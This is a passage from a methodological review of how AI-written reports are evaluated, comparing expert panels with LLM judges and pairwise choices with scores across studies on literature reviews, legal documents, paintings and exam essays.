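A language model, Qwen3-235B, judged 500 of the same comparisons. It ranked the human drafts eighth out of ten, while the experts had ranked them first. Zhao and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.467 with the experts' overall ranking and attribute the poor match to the model's preference for AI-style writing. Calculating the correlation from the two published rankings gives 0.64. The reported figure may be lower because it uses only the experts' verdicts on the 500 comparisons.

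Qwen3 ranked the nine AI systems almost exactly as the experts did, with a correlation of 0.97 when the human drafts are excluded. Nearly all its error came from how it ranked the human drafts. A developer comparing AI systems might find such a judge adequate, but it would be badly misleading about whether AI had caught up with people.

The researchers then gave the judge up to nine examples for each comparison: earlier pairs of drafts with the experts' verdicts, and research gaps taken from human drafts. This version, called LitJudge, reached a correlation of 0.792. Since Qwen3 had already ordered the AI systems well, most of the gain probably came from ranking the human drafts higher. The judge may have learned to recognise what makes a review useful, or only that human-looking drafts tend to win. Testing LitJudge on pairs of AI drafts alone would help show which.

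The weakness also depends on the model. Without any examples, GPT-5.4 reached 0.770 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 0.809.

### What could explain the opposite results

The two studies differ in almost every part of the design:

| | *OpenScholar* | *LitReview Arena* |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | 16 | 105 |
| Subjects | Computer science, physics, biomedicine | AI |
| Task | Answer a specific question | Review a whole topic |
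| Human text | About 290 words, written in 57 minutes | Author, length and time not stated |
| AI systems | GPT-4o and two versions of OpenScholar | Nine systems, mostly from 2025 |
| Overall question | Which answer is better? | Which draft is the better starting point? |
| AI win rate without ties | 37%, 58% and 75% | 23% |

Ties can't explain the difference. *OpenScholar* counts them against the AI system, so leaving them out, as *LitReview Arena* does, would widen the gap. Counting each tie as half a win in *LitReview Arena* would raise the 23%, but not above 50%.

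**The systems' release dates** can't explain the difference either, because the newer systems did worse. *LitReview Arena* includes many plain language models, which lower the average. But even GPT-4o alone, the weakest system in *OpenScholar* and older than GPT-5.2, won 37% of its decisive comparisons. GPT-4o is unlikely to have been better than most of its successors, so its competition was probably easier.

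The question judges were asked may have had some effect on the results. *LitReview Arena* told judges to look for structure and original research suggestions, where the human drafts had their largest leads, while *OpenScholar* asked about coverage, organisation and relevance. But a difference in the overall question can't explain the opposite results on coverage, which both studies asked about. Both versions of OpenScholar beat the human answers on coverage, while the human drafts in *LitReview Arena* beat every AI system on it.

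Length could have contributed to both results. OpenScholar's answers were at least twice as long as the human ones. In *LitReview Arena*, the human drafts may have been longer. Claude Opus 4.5 used about 5,500 tokens per topic, so its drafts can't have been much longer than 4,000 words, while published AI surveys are often dozens of pages long. If the human drafts came from such surveys, judges who preferred the longer text would have produced both results. The test with shortened answers makes length unlikely to be the full explanation for the result in *OpenScholar*, but *LitReview Arena* has no similar test.

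**The human baseline** is the most likely main cause. One researcher with an hour to investigate a question can find about six papers and write a few paragraphs. Zhao and colleagues call their human drafts expert-written but don't state who wrote them. The topics came from surveys with more than 50 citations each. If the drafts also came from those surveys, the AI systems were competing with work that several specialists may have spent months on and that reviewers had helped improve. Some judges might also have recognised a survey they had read.

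The published data rule out ties as the cause and make the systems' dates an unlikely one. They can't separate the effects of the human drafts' quality, the drafts' length, and the difference between answering a question and reviewing a topic. To separate these, researchers could have the same judges compare one system's reviews with three human versions on each topic: one written in an hour, one in a week and a published survey, each in full and shortened form.

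### What "preferred to a human expert" means

Both studies represent the expert with a single text, written under particular conditions. Researchers who read quickly usually preferred OpenScholar-GPT4o's answer to one that another researcher had written in an hour. This is useful to know, because researchers often have only an hour, and the system took about a minute and a half. The result doesn't show that the system knows a field better than a specialist does, so the phrase "outperforms PhDs" in the Times Higher Education headline is too broad.

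The system's 23.0% win rate is harder to interpret because it is unknown how much effort went into the human drafts. The rate would be respectable for a system that works in minutes if those drafts were published surveys, but poor if researchers had written them in an afternoon.

Expert preference is also a weak test of accuracy. Experts preferred GPT-4o's answers to the human ones almost a third of the time, even though its citations hardly ever supported its text. Anyone relying on a review needs a separate check of its claims, even if experts preferred it to a human one.

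## Expert panels and automatic judges on the same reports

Experts who compare long reports rarely have time to check the facts in them. In *MADE*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore gave the experts a sheet of verified figures with the reports, and gave the same sheet to an automatic judge. The experts and the judge ranked the systems in the same order. In *Who Prefers Structured Reasoning?*, a workshop paper from the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, automatic judges clearly favoured one system, but the experts did not.

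### Three reports and a fact sheet

MADE is a Huawei system that explains how language models performed on tests in many languages. When a developer asks, for example, where a new version of a model got worse, MADE searches 8.66 million test records and writes a report. The researchers compared it with nanobot, a general-purpose AI agent, and "cot", a single language model told to reason step by step. All three ran on the same Gemini model.

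The comparison covered ten questions in each of 12 languages, or 120 sets of three reports. Senior specialists from a company's language-service centre read the unlabelled reports in random order. They rated each report from 1 to 10 on seven qualities, including whether it answered the question, had traceable figures and gave usable advice. They also stated which report in each pair they preferred. A stronger Gemini model scored the same seven qualities.

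Data analysts had prepared the fact sheet from the raw records, listing the relevant statistics, the sample sizes and examples of failures. In one case from the paper, a developer wanted to know which subjects got worse in Korean when a model was scaled up. The sheet showed an overall gain of 13.32 percentage points but losses in algebra and IT. MADE's report gave both, while nanobot's described a broad improvement and cot's only called the larger model better. A reader with the sheet can spot those omissions in a minute, without having to search the records.

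The sheet therefore removes most of the research from the judging. It also makes it easier for the experts and the model to agree, since they check the reports against the same answers and any gap in the sheet affects both. The model had instructions to deduct points for example cases that weren't on the sheet, so a report could lose points for including a real failure that the analysts had left out.

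| System | Win rate, experts | Win rate, automatic judge | Mean score, experts | Mean score, automatic judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MADE | 87.9% | 96.2% | 7.41 | 8.10 |
| nanobot | 40.6% | 39.2% | 5.93 | 5.35 |
| cot | 21.5% | 14.6% | 5.37 | 3.85 |

The judge agreed with the experts on 79.4% of the pairs and picked the same best report in 80.8% of the sets. Liu and colleagues conclude that it is a reliable substitute for large-scale comparisons. But always ranking MADE first, nanobot second and cot third, without reading the reports, would have matched the experts on 78% to 86% of the pairs, with half credit for ties. The range is wide because the paper doesn't give separate results for each pair of systems. The comparison is rough because the researchers don't state how they counted ties in the 79.4%. Even so, that figure is little evidence that the judge can detect when MADE has written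 the weaker report. The paper also doesn't report how often two experts agreed.

The ranking was less stable within individual languages. In Arabic and Thai, the experts ranked cot above nanobot, but the automatic judge scored nanobot higher in both languages on the full set of 54 questions. In French, MADE beat nanobot by only 65% to 55%. With ten questions per language, these differences could easily be due to chance.

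The reviewers weren't entirely independent, although none were authors of the paper. They came from the team whose working routine MADE imitates, and specialists from that team had helped write its questions and instructions. They may have liked reports that resembled their own.

The automatic judge also exaggerated MADE's lead over nanobot, putting it at 2.75 points where the experts put it at 1.48. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), a study of AI-written stories, found a more extreme case, in which a group of automatic judges preferred the reasoning model's stories 98.3% of the time and people preferred them 58.0% of the time.

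### When the experts already knew it

*Who Prefers Structured Reasoning?* compared two ways of having a language model analyse a collection of documents: a single prompt, and a pipeline with separate steps for identifying the documents' hidden assumptions, looking for what is missing, finding patterns and challenging the conclusions. The collections held 758 documents on machine learning, hand surgery and defence policy.

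Automatic judges from three model families all favoured the pipeline. Its advantage ranged from 15.6% to 32.0% with Claude Opus 4.6, from 9.4% to 25.3% with GPT-5.2 and from 7.6% to 26.9% with GLM-5. When models from two families chose the better analysis without scoring criteria, they chose the pipeline's 96.2% of the time, so the preference didn't come from the wording of the criteria.

Four experts compared the analyses without knowing which method had produced each one. Two preferred the single prompt's analysis because it was more concrete and more careful with facts. One preferred the pipeline's analysis for the depth of its inferences, and one saw no meaningful difference.

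The automatic judges had given the pipeline its highest scores for identifying unstated assumptions. The experts who preferred the single prompt considered these assumptions common knowledge in their field. Suppose an analysis of hand surgery points out that the studies all assume patients will do their exercises after the operation. A language model can confirm that the papers never state this and give credit for the discovery, but a hand surgeon already knows it from training.

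*Who Prefers Structured Reasoning?* concludes that what a specialist literature leaves implicit is mostly what specialists already know, so any AI judge will mistake it for insight. The first claim is plausible, but the second goes too far, because a judge given a list of what people in the field take for granted might do better. This would be cheap to test. Rewording the instructions alone may not be enough. In *Savaal* (2025), a study of AI-written questions for learners, GPT-4o's ratings didn't match those of human experts, even after extensive prompt tuning, though GPT-4o is now an old model.

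The fact sheet probably explains much of the difference from MADE. It listed much of what a good report needed, and the weaker systems visibly failed to include it. Over all the questions, the automatic judge gave MADE 5.80 out of 10 for traceable figures, nanobot 1.98 and cot 0.82. An invented number is a fault for any reader, but whether a true statement is worth making depends on what the reader already knows, which a fact sheet doesn't cover.

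### What four people can show

If specialists shared the automatic judges' 96.2% preference for the pipeline, the chance that at most one of four specialists would choose it would be about 1 in 5,000. Four people are therefore enough to show that specialists don't share the models' near-unanimous preference.

A sample of four is too small to show what specialists prefer. One of the four favoured the pipeline, which gives a 95% interval of about 5% to 70% for the share of specialists who would choose it, so a clear majority could still prefer it.

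The four experts also covered three fields, so if each judged only their own, at least one field had no more than one expert. An apparent difference in the experts' taste could then be a difference between subjects, for example if the pipeline did better on defence policy than on surgery.

### What written reasons add

The reasons behind the verdicts suggest keeping the pipeline's inferences, cutting the statements that any specialist would skip and checking the facts more carefully. The developers could not have learned this from the bare result of two against, one for and one neutral.

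A comment can also reveal a fault that nobody had thought to ask about, such as the stray black squares in GPT-5's PDFs that came to light in *GDPval*. It can even identify a fault that both documents share, which a preference between them cannot record. In the 2023 study of long answers by Xu, Song and colleagues, an expert compared two explanations of why people go bald on top and chose the one that covered both hormones and the environment, but noted that neither mentioned genetics.

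Comments can show that the criteria themselves are wrong. In *Who Prefers Structured Reasoning?*, the automatic judges scored the pipeline highest for surfacing assumptions, which some experts counted against it. If the experts had been asked to rate how well each analysis surfaced assumptions, they might have given high marks without revealing their objection. In the 2023 study, ease of understanding decided more choices than any other quality, among both experts and crowdworkers. The researchers noted that earlier work on long answers had never measured it.

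Some developers now build automatic judges from the reasons experts give for their verdicts. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) describes interviews in which senior specialists assess the same AI responses and explain their thinking. A small in-house group turns the transcripts into written standards, then revises the standards until other experts can apply them consistently. The specialists disagreed about hard cases but reached their verdicts through similar steps, which developers couldn't have learned from scores alone. A judge built this way will still miss any fault that didn't come up in the interviews, so it needs new comments from time to time.

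### The limits of written reasons

Experts' reasons for their choices take time to write and to analyse. The experts in the 2023 study had to write a paragraph explaining every choice and spent 15 to 30 minutes on each question, although most of the answers were short. The researchers then sorted the points in a sample of the explanations into nine categories by hand. This sorting also requires judgement, since one reader may file the comment that an answer "only deals with half the question" under completeness and another may file it under relevance.

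Optional comments cost less but are incomplete. Liu and colleagues let their reviewers add notes but kept them for internal use, so outsiders can't find out why the Thai specialists preferred cot to nanobot. Reviewers with strong opinions may also be more likely to comment, which makes the comments a poor guide to how common a complaint is. In a study with four experts, even a reason that two of them share needs further checking.

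The reason someone gives for a decision may not be the real one. *Judge AI* (2026) discusses an experiment by Spamann and Klöhn in which judges ruled on a criminal conviction and explained their decisions in a short paragraph. Sympathy seems to have influenced the decisions, but the judges avoided mentioning it. In three cases, the judge voted to overturn the conviction but gave an explanation that pointed towards upholding it.

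An expert impressed by a long reference list could likewise sincerely praise the report's depth of analysis. A comment that identifies a specific mistake is easier to trust because someone else can check it. To test general reasons such as depth, researchers need an experiment that changes one feature and keeps the others the same, as the OpenScholar team tried to do when it shortened the answers.

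### How close automatic judges come

Two recent studies differ widely on how well an automatic judge can predict which of two research reports people prefer. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CompareDR*, report 86% agreement. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, which collected verdicts on 5,651 pairs of reports, gives a figure of 66% for its best judge.

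| | *CompareDR* | The 5,651-pair study |
|---|---|---|
| Human verdict | One reviewer from the project team | Majority of three experts |
| Pairs of reports | 80, with small, medium and large gaps in machine scores | The two best reports for each question |
| Agreement between two people | Not measured | 71.4% |
| Model asked directly | 83.75% (GPT-5.5) | 59.9% (GPT-5) |
| Best method | 86.25% | 65.7% |

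The choice of pairs probably explains much of the gap, since large differences in quality are easier to see. GPT-5.5 is also newer than GPT-5, and the studies used different reports and people, so the table can't show how much judges have improved.

The best method in *CompareDR* scores each report against criteria written for the task, compares the two reports passage by passage and checks important claims against their sources. It matched 69 of the 80 human verdicts (86.25%, with a 95% interval from 77.5% to 93.75%), for a kappa of 0.746. GPT-5.5 matched 67 when it was simply shown both reports. The difference of two pairs is well within chance, and the method did equally well without feedback from the source checks.

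The reviewer called seven of the 80 pairs a tie. The method missed all seven, and in its other four errors it picked the opposite winner, so it must have declared no ties. It agreed with the reviewer on 95% of the 73 pairs where the reviewer named a winner. Judges like this may be bad at recognising ties even if they are good at picking winners.

Agreement was lowest on the quality of the evidence, at 58.75%. The model may have misjudged the evidence, or the reviewer may not have opened the sources. The data don't show which, because only one person judged each pair. The 86% therefore measures how well the method predicts a single reviewer's judgment, and Wu and colleagues have no figure for agreement between two reviewers to compare it with.

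The larger study had 16 experts, each with at least a master's degree, and three of them judged each pair. The three were unanimous on 57.8% of the pairs, and kappa was 0.43. Agreement was higher on subjects with more checkable content, with a kappa of 0.50 for law and regulation compared with 0.35 for the arts.

### Is human agreement a ceiling?

The 5,651-pair study treats the 71.4% agreement between experts as a practical upper limit for any model trained on their verdicts. It concludes that its own model, at 65.7%, has closed most of the gap and that the remaining errors come largely from ambiguous pairs. This conclusion may be wrong, because the model had to match the majority verdict of three experts, which is easier to predict than the verdict of one.

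How much easier depends on why the experts disagree. Suppose that on every pair, each expert has an 83% chance of choosing the report that most experts would prefer. Two experts then agree 0.83² + 0.17², or about 71%, of the time. Now suppose instead that all experts agree on 43% of the pairs and that opinion is evenly divided on the rest. Two experts again agree about 71% of the time, since 0.43 + 0.57/2 is about 0.71. The best possible judge would do very differently in the two cases:

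| | Every pair equally hard | Some pairs clear, the rest evenly divided |
|---|---|---|
| Two experts agree | 71% | 71% |
| Best judge matches one expert | 83% | 71% |
| Best judge matches the majority of three | 92% | 71% |

The true limit for this study is therefore somewhere between 71% and 92%. The model has covered nearly three quarters of the distance from guessing to the limit if the limit is 71%, but little more than a third if it is 92%, in which case a better model could avoid most of its errors. The share of unanimous verdicts can't show which is closer to the truth, because it would be about 57% in both cases. Collecting more votes on the same pairs would help. With nine experts, a limit of 71% would produce many 7–2 and 8–1 splits, while a limit of 92% would produce unanimous verdicts and near-even splits. Reporting the model's accuracy on the unanimous pairs would also help.

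The same problem arises when the target is an average rating. If R is the correlation between two individual raters, the reliability of the average of k raters is

R_k = kR / (1 + (k − 1)R)

and the highest correlation that a perfect judge could expect to reach with that average is √R_k. *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026) applies this to 80 people who rated the fluency of language learners. The correlation between two raters was only 0.371, but R_80 is 0.979, so the limit is about 0.99. One rater's scores correlated at just 0.62 with the average. A machine that reached 0.70 would beat a single human rater and still be far from the limit.

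Researchers can compare an automatic judge fairly with a person by taking one rater out of the panel and using that rater's agreement with the rest as a human baseline. He, Shan and colleagues (2026) applied this method in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* to three sets of ratings of computer code and short texts about code. The best automatic judges from the original studies fell below the human baseline overall, and three newer models did not consistently do better.

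He and colleagues also explain why automatic judges can seem better than people on disputed items. Researchers class an item as disputed because its raters gave different scores, so those raters are bound to agree poorly with one another. An outsider, whose score wasn't used to select the items, tends to give a score nearer the middle. When the researchers put a human rater in the outsider's place on disputed code summaries, that person showed the same apparent advantage as the model.

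High agreement between people doesn't prove that they are measuring the right thing. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, compared one automatic judge with two groups who had rated the same 1,600 summaries. The judge's scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with those of three experts, depending on the quality rated, but at only 0.03 to 0.07 with those of five crowdworkers. Each crowdworker's ratings correlated at more than 0.6 with the average of the other four, so they weren't answering at random.

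The experts saw one another's first-round scores before their second round of ratings, and their agreement on a measure similar to kappa rose from 0.41 to 0.71. A limit calculated from the second round would partly reflect this sharing of scores.

The crowdworkers' ratings varied with the article being summarised and hardly at all with the system that wrote the summary. By the formula, a perfect judge could have reached a correlation of about 0.9 with their average rating, but its scores would have been almost no help in telling which system wrote better summaries.

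## Comparing against scoring, with the same judges

When judges choose the better of two reports, differences in how strictly they score don't affect the result, but their choices may still be no more reliable than scores. To test this, researchers need the same people to judge the same items both ways. Otherwise, any difference in agreement could come from the people or the items.

### Fifteen experts and 150 paintings

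Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, ran such a test on Chinese paintings. Their dataset, PPaint, has 50 flower-and-bird paintings, 50 landscapes and 50 figure paintings. A separate group of five specialists from fine-arts academies judged each category. The 15 experts first rated every painting in their category from 1 to 5 on brush technique, colour, composition, artistic conception and overall quality. After a two-day break, they compared the same paintings in pairs, choosing the better one on each criterion or declaring a tie. Each expert judged 612 of the 1,225 possible pairs.

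The experts agreed more when they chose than when they rated:

| Measure | Choices | Ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Kendall's W | 0.795 | 0.697 |
| Split-half correlation | 0.836 | 0.757 |

Kendall's W measures how well several judges agree on a ranking. It adds up the ranks that each item received and looks at how widely the totals vary. For m judges and n items,

W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n))

where S is the sum of the squared differences between each item's total and the average total. Suppose two judges rank three paintings A, B, C and a third ranks them B, A, C. The totals are 4, 5 and 9, and the average is 6. S is therefore 4 + 1 + 9 = 14, and W is 0.78. Identical rankings give a W of 1, and five judges who ranked at random would average 0.2.

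The split-half correlation shows how much the result depends on which experts took part. The researchers repeatedly split the five experts into two groups, made a ranking from each group's judgements and measured how closely the two rankings matched.

W was higher for choices than for ratings in 14 of the 15 combinations of category and quality. The advantage was largest for overall quality and artistic conception and smallest for colour, so comparison may help most when the criterion is vague. Differences in strictness can't explain the gap, because W uses only the order in which each expert places the paintings. The experts' average ratings ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, but an expert who rates every painting one point lower doesn't reduce W.

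### Twelve times as many choices as ratings

The experts made 45,900 choices but only 3,750 ratings. For each quality, an expert compared each painting with others about 24 times but rated it only once. Random slips largely cancel out when 24 choices per painting are combined into a ranking.

Zhao and colleagues therefore converted the ratings into verdicts on the same 612 pairs. An expert who had rated one painting 4 and another 3 was counted as choosing the first, and equal ratings counted as a tie. Each method supplied one verdict per expert on each pair, with no averaging. Fleiss' kappa was 0.373 for the choices and 0.306 for the converted ratings. All five experts agreed on 42.4% of the pairs when they chose and on 28.7% when they rated. The researchers conclude that the advantage comes from comparison itself.

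Part of the difference in kappa may come from the coarse rating scale. With only five possible scores for 50 paintings, many pairs tie even though the expert might have had a preference, and a tie from one expert and a win from another count as a disagreement. Kendall's tau, which adjusts for ties in its most common form, shows almost no gap, averaging 0.552 between two experts for choices and 0.532 for ratings. A 10-point scale might have removed much of the difference in kappa.

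The control also didn't equalise effort, since the experts spent about 108 hours comparing and 7 hours rating. They always rated first, so they knew the paintings better by the time they compared them. The researchers acknowledge that this familiarity may have had some effect.

### Giving a ranking an absolute level

As with reports, choosing between paintings ranks them but doesn't show how good any of them are. Scores based on these choices also can't be compared across categories.

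Zhao and colleagues used some of the ratings to fix the level:

1. They selected anchors, which are paintings that the five experts had rated almost identically. For each quality in each category, they looked for two anchors at each of the levels 2, 3 and 4.
2. They gave each anchor a target Elo score, with 400 points between neighbouring levels. They then went through all the choices 150 times to update the Elo scores, and after each pass moved the anchors 15% of the way back to their targets.
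3. They converted the Elo scores to the 1-to-5 scale with an S-shaped curve fitted to the anchors.

The curve is

score = 1 + 4 / (1 + e^−(aq + b))

where q is the Elo score and a and b are fitted constants. When aq + b is 0, the painting scores 3. At about 1.1 it scores 4, and no value takes it above 5.

With the same anchors, a different statistical model gave scores that differed from the first model's by only 0.16 points on average. Without anchors, the difference was 0.28 points, so the anchors make the result less dependent on the choice of model. The overall level of the scores could still be wrong, because both models used the same anchors, and five experts can agree on a score that others would find too generous.

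Evaluators could anchor AI-written reports in the same way, by including a few reports that several experts consider barely good enough to use and checking whether the winning system's reports beat them. The professional's work in *GDPval* already serves as a reference point of this kind.

Raters can also score texts against benchmark texts. Bouwer et al., in *Comparative approaches to the assessment of writing*, found that these ratings closely matched the results of pairwise comparison, but the ratings clustered in the middle of the scale, which makes it harder to identify the very best and worst texts.

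### What paintings can't show about reports

The painting study shows that trained specialists can agree more when they choose between two works than when they rate each on a five-point scale, but it doesn't show that the same is true of long documents. An expert can see two paintings at once, and the typical comparison took less than half a minute. Someone comparing two 50-page reports has to remember the first while reading the second, which could add errors. Paintings also contain no citations or calculations to check, so the study can't show which method is better at catching factual mistakes. Few evaluators could afford to pay each expert to compare every report 24 times.

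Studies of shorter material had similar results to the painting study. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), eight people judged how well captions fitted images, and they were faster and agreed more when they compared than when they scored. Zhao and colleagues cite *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (2025) for a similar result with translations.

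### Lawyers compare and score legal work

*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is the test closest to the case of long AI-written documents. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote three documents for each of 30 legal tasks, with instructions to make one excellent, one good and one intermediate. The same 51 lawyers used both methods, alternating from task to task. For any one task, a lawyer either compared the three documents in pairs or scored each one against a detailed list of criteria, never both.

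When the lawyers compared two documents, they preferred the one with the higher intended quality 66.9% of the time. When they scored documents, the one with the higher intended quality got the higher score 54.2% of the time, with ties counted as half. The 95% interval for the difference is 7 to 19 percentage points. Comparing was also faster, with a median of 1.92 minutes per pair against 4.73 minutes per scored document.

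Length probably explains much of this advantage. The better document was also longer in 99.3% of the comparisons. Yang and colleagues therefore regenerated the weaker documents to be longer than the excellent ones, and asked 12 of the lawyers to judge 300 pairs again. The excellent documents' win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

If being longer helps a document as much as being shorter hurts it, length accounts for half of that 26.6-point drop, or 13.3 points. That is about two thirds of the 20.3 points by which the original win rate exceeded chance. Without the effect of length, the win rate would be about 57%, not far above the 54.2% from scoring. Longer legal work may really be better, because it can cover more exceptions and risks. The lawyers didn't score the reversed pairs, so we can't tell whether length would have affected their scores as much.

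The short judging times also suggest that many lawyers skimmed. At 250 words a minute, a person can read about 480 words in 1.92 minutes, which is less than the typical difference in length between the two documents (almost 600 words). Each document appeared in two of a lawyer's three comparisons, so the lawyer had sometimes read it already, but there was still little time to check the legal reasoning.

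The lawyers also gave a single overall verdict when they compared but assessed many separate criteria when they scored, so the study changed two things at once. About three quarters of the results on individual criteria were ties between documents of different quality, so the criteria may simply have been poor at separating these documents. Asking for a single overall score for each document would have been a fairer test of comparing against scoring.

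### The noise in each judgement decides which method wins

*When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014) explains why comparisons can be more informative than scores in practice, even though scores should in theory always be at least as informative because they also show which item is higher. People don't compare two things by first giving each a number, so a direct comparison may contain less error than one derived from two scores.

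In their model, every item has a true value and every judgement adds random error, or noise. Suppose judges give n scores spread evenly over d items, and the noise has standard deviation σ_c. The best method of estimation then has an average squared error per item of

dσ_c² / n

For comparisons with noise σ_o, the corresponding error lies between two multiples of dσ_o² / n. Both formulas depend on the numbers of items and judgements in the same way, so once there are enough judgements, collecting more doesn't change which method is better. That depends on how noisy the two kinds of judgement are, but the model doesn't give a usable threshold because the upper multiple is at least 400,000 times the lower one.

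Shah and colleagues tested the idea on online workers, whom they randomly assigned to give numbers or to compare. The two methods therefore had different judges, although random assignment should have made the groups similar. Two of the tasks show how noise affects the result:

| Task | Pairs in wrong order, comparing | Pairs in wrong order, scoring | Final squared error, comparing | Final squared error, scoring |
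|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 0.168 | 0.330 |
| Spelling mistakes in a paragraph | 40% | 46% | 0.358 | 0.350 |

Most people have little idea how many miles separate two cities but can often tell which of two distances is greater. On this task, comparing was far less noisy than scoring and halved the final error. With spelling mistakes, comparing was only slightly less noisy, and the final errors were almost equal. The researchers had rescaled all the estimates to match the true range, which gave the comparisons an absolute scale they normally lack.

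They recommend trying both methods on a few items with known answers before choosing one. Reports have no known quality score, but evaluators could add errors to some of them and see which method detects the damage more often.

### How many comparisons a school essay needs

Education researchers have studied marking exams by comparison, which they call comparative judgement, since at least the 1990s. Many teachers or examiners each judge pairs of essays, and a statistical model turns their choices into a score for every essay. Reliability in this field usually means the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between essays rather than error. *Comparative judgement as a research tool* describes this measure and split-half correlation as the two widely used ones.

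Across 49 assessments of this kind, judges needed 10 to 14 comparisons per text to reach a reliability of 0.70, and 26 to 37 to reach 0.90. Each comparison covers two texts, so comparing each of 100 essays 12 times takes 600 comparisons in total.

Studies of AI-written reports collect far fewer comparisons per document. In *Deep Academic Survey*, each manuscript on a computer-science topic was compared six times, too few to give it a precise score. The comparisons were still enough to identify the best system, DAS, because it took part in 153 of them across all the topics.

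Benton and Gallacher doubt that comparing essays has any special advantage over marking them. In *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking?*, they analysed English essays from the GCSE, an exam pupils in England take at about 16. Examiners had compared the essays and also marked them several times. Benton and Gallacher tested how well each set of scores predicted the pupils' results in other assessments, and concluded that any advantage of comparing could be due to the number of judgements.

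Walland and Benton (2026), in *Multiple marking methods as alternatives to single marker analytical essay marking*, found that a simpler form of scoring can do at least as well. They recruited 15 GCSE examiners and used a separate set of 150 essays for each method, with the sets matched by their original marks. In the simpler scoring, examiners chose one broad level for content and another for technical accuracy, but did not choose an exact mark within each level.

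| Method | Reliability | Correlation with marks on a similar essay |
|---|---|---|
| Ten comparisons per essay | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Three quick scores per essay | 0.84 | 0.71 |

The three scores also took about half as long as the ten comparisons. The reliability figures aren't strictly comparable because the researchers had to calculate them differently, but the correlations can be compared directly, and they were equal.

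A GCSE examiner took 8.9 minutes to mark an essay in the usual detailed way, 3.7 minutes to compare a pair and 3.1 minutes to give a quick score. Comparing is faster than marking against detailed criteria, but not necessarily faster than giving a simple overall score. This difference helps explain why comparing looked so fast in the legal study.

### Adaptive pairing can inflate reliability

Some comparison software uses adaptive pairing, which chooses each new pair based on the results so far. It usually matches essays that seem close in quality, because comparing an excellent essay with a terrible one provides little information. *Using adaptive comparative judgement to obtain a highly reliable rank order* (Whitehouse and Pollitt, 2012) reported a reliability of 0.97 for 564 geography essays judged by 23 teachers and examiners.

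Tom Bramley, a researcher at Cambridge Assessment, warned that such reliability figures can be too high. Suppose an average essay wins its first few comparisons by luck. The software then pairs it mostly with other high-scoring essays, and rarely with the average ones that would reveal the mistake. Unlucky essays get stuck at the bottom in the same way. The scores spread out more than the true differences justify, and the reliability formula counts the extra spread as real differences between essays. *Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement (ACJ) as an assessment tool*, which is broadly favourable to the method, accepts that the adaptive pairing had a problem.

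A later experiment with GCSE English essays measured the size of the effect. Adaptive pairing gave a reliability of 0.97. The researchers then had judges compare every possible pair in a subset of the essays, and used the results to correct the figure to 0.84. A separate study without adaptive pairing had a reliability of only 0.72. Its scores still correlated slightly better with other measures of the pupils' ability, so the higher reliability didn't mean more accurate scores.

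Evaluators can avoid the problem by fixing the pairs in advance or choosing them at random. If they use adaptive pairing, they can run it separately with two groups of judges and check whether both groups produce similar scores.

### When ratings and choices disagree

*Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) compares people's ratings of short AI responses, from 1 to 7, with people's choices between the same responses in 500 pairs. The ratings and choices disagreed on about 60% of pairs. Thirteen people gave the ratings and 13 others made the choices, so the disagreement doesn't show that people contradict themselves, although later work sometimes cites it as evidence of that.

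The 60% also includes many mild disagreements:

| Ratings and choices | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Same verdict | 40.6% |
| One a tie, the other a winner | 45.0% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% |

With half credit for ties, the methods agree about 63% of the time. Under the same rule, one person's choices matched the majority choice of three others 62.7% of the time. Much of the disagreement between the methods is therefore probably ordinary disagreement between people. When people in a further test rated both responses side by side, the results still differed from those of the separate ratings on 58% of the pairs.

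GPT-3.5, a language model, judged the same responses by both scoring and comparison. The two methods gave the same verdict on 42% of pairs and opposite winners on about 9%. A single judge can therefore give contradictory verdicts, but these figures are weak evidence of how often a human expert would.

Whether judges compare answers or rate them can still affect a study's conclusion. Bansal and colleagues built two improved versions of a chatbot, one using ratings and the other using choices. When people compared the answers with those of a reference system, the version built from choices improved on the original chatbot's win rate by 11.2 percentage points and the version built from ratings by 5.3. When people rated the answers instead, the gains were 4.3 points for the version built from choices and 5.0 for the one built from ratings.

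Collecting both ratings and choices would help in a comparison of long reports. After reading each report, the expert could rate it as usable as it stands, usable after editing or unusable, and then choose the better one. The ratings would show whether the chosen report is good enough to use, which the choice alone doesn't show. If an expert prefers the report they rated lower, the evaluators can ask whether they made a mistake or saw a quality that the rating scale doesn't cover.

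Experts who score and compare documents in one sitting may make their scores and comparisons match, so agreement between them isn't independent evidence that either is right. The painting experts had a two-day break between rating and comparing, but with a similar break, experts judging reports would have to read everything twice.

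## How well the source can be hidden

Judges can sometimes recognise a document's source even after evaluators have removed the name. They may then favour a familiar system or mark down anything that looks machine-made, and their verdict will still count as blind.

### What the studies hid and what still showed

Three of the studies described earlier hid different things:

| Study | What the researchers hid | What could still give the source away |
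|---|---|---|
| *GDPval* | AI systems' names in the file names | Em dashes in OpenAI's work, first-person phrasing in Claude's, Grok's name in its own text |
| *Deep Academic Survey* | System names and file identifiers, with new letters for each topic | Length and figures |
| ScholarQA-CS2 | Each system's own format | Wording and choice of content |

Patwardhan and colleagues left the style and content alone, but they could have removed some clues without affecting quality, such as Grok's name, which a simple search would have found. Other clues affected the quality themselves. Experts were right to penalise the stray black squares in GPT-5's PDFs, but an expert who had seen them once could also use them to recognise GPT-5's next PDF.

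Xu and colleagues changed each system's letter from topic to topic, but length still set the systems apart. AutoSurvey's manuscripts averaged 112 pages, DAS's 47 and Naive RAG's 14. Visual elements also set DAS apart. On the 21 computer-science topics, the automatic judge Qwen3.5 gave them the top score of 5 in every DAS manuscript and the lowest score of 1 in at least 15 of each rival's 21 manuscripts.

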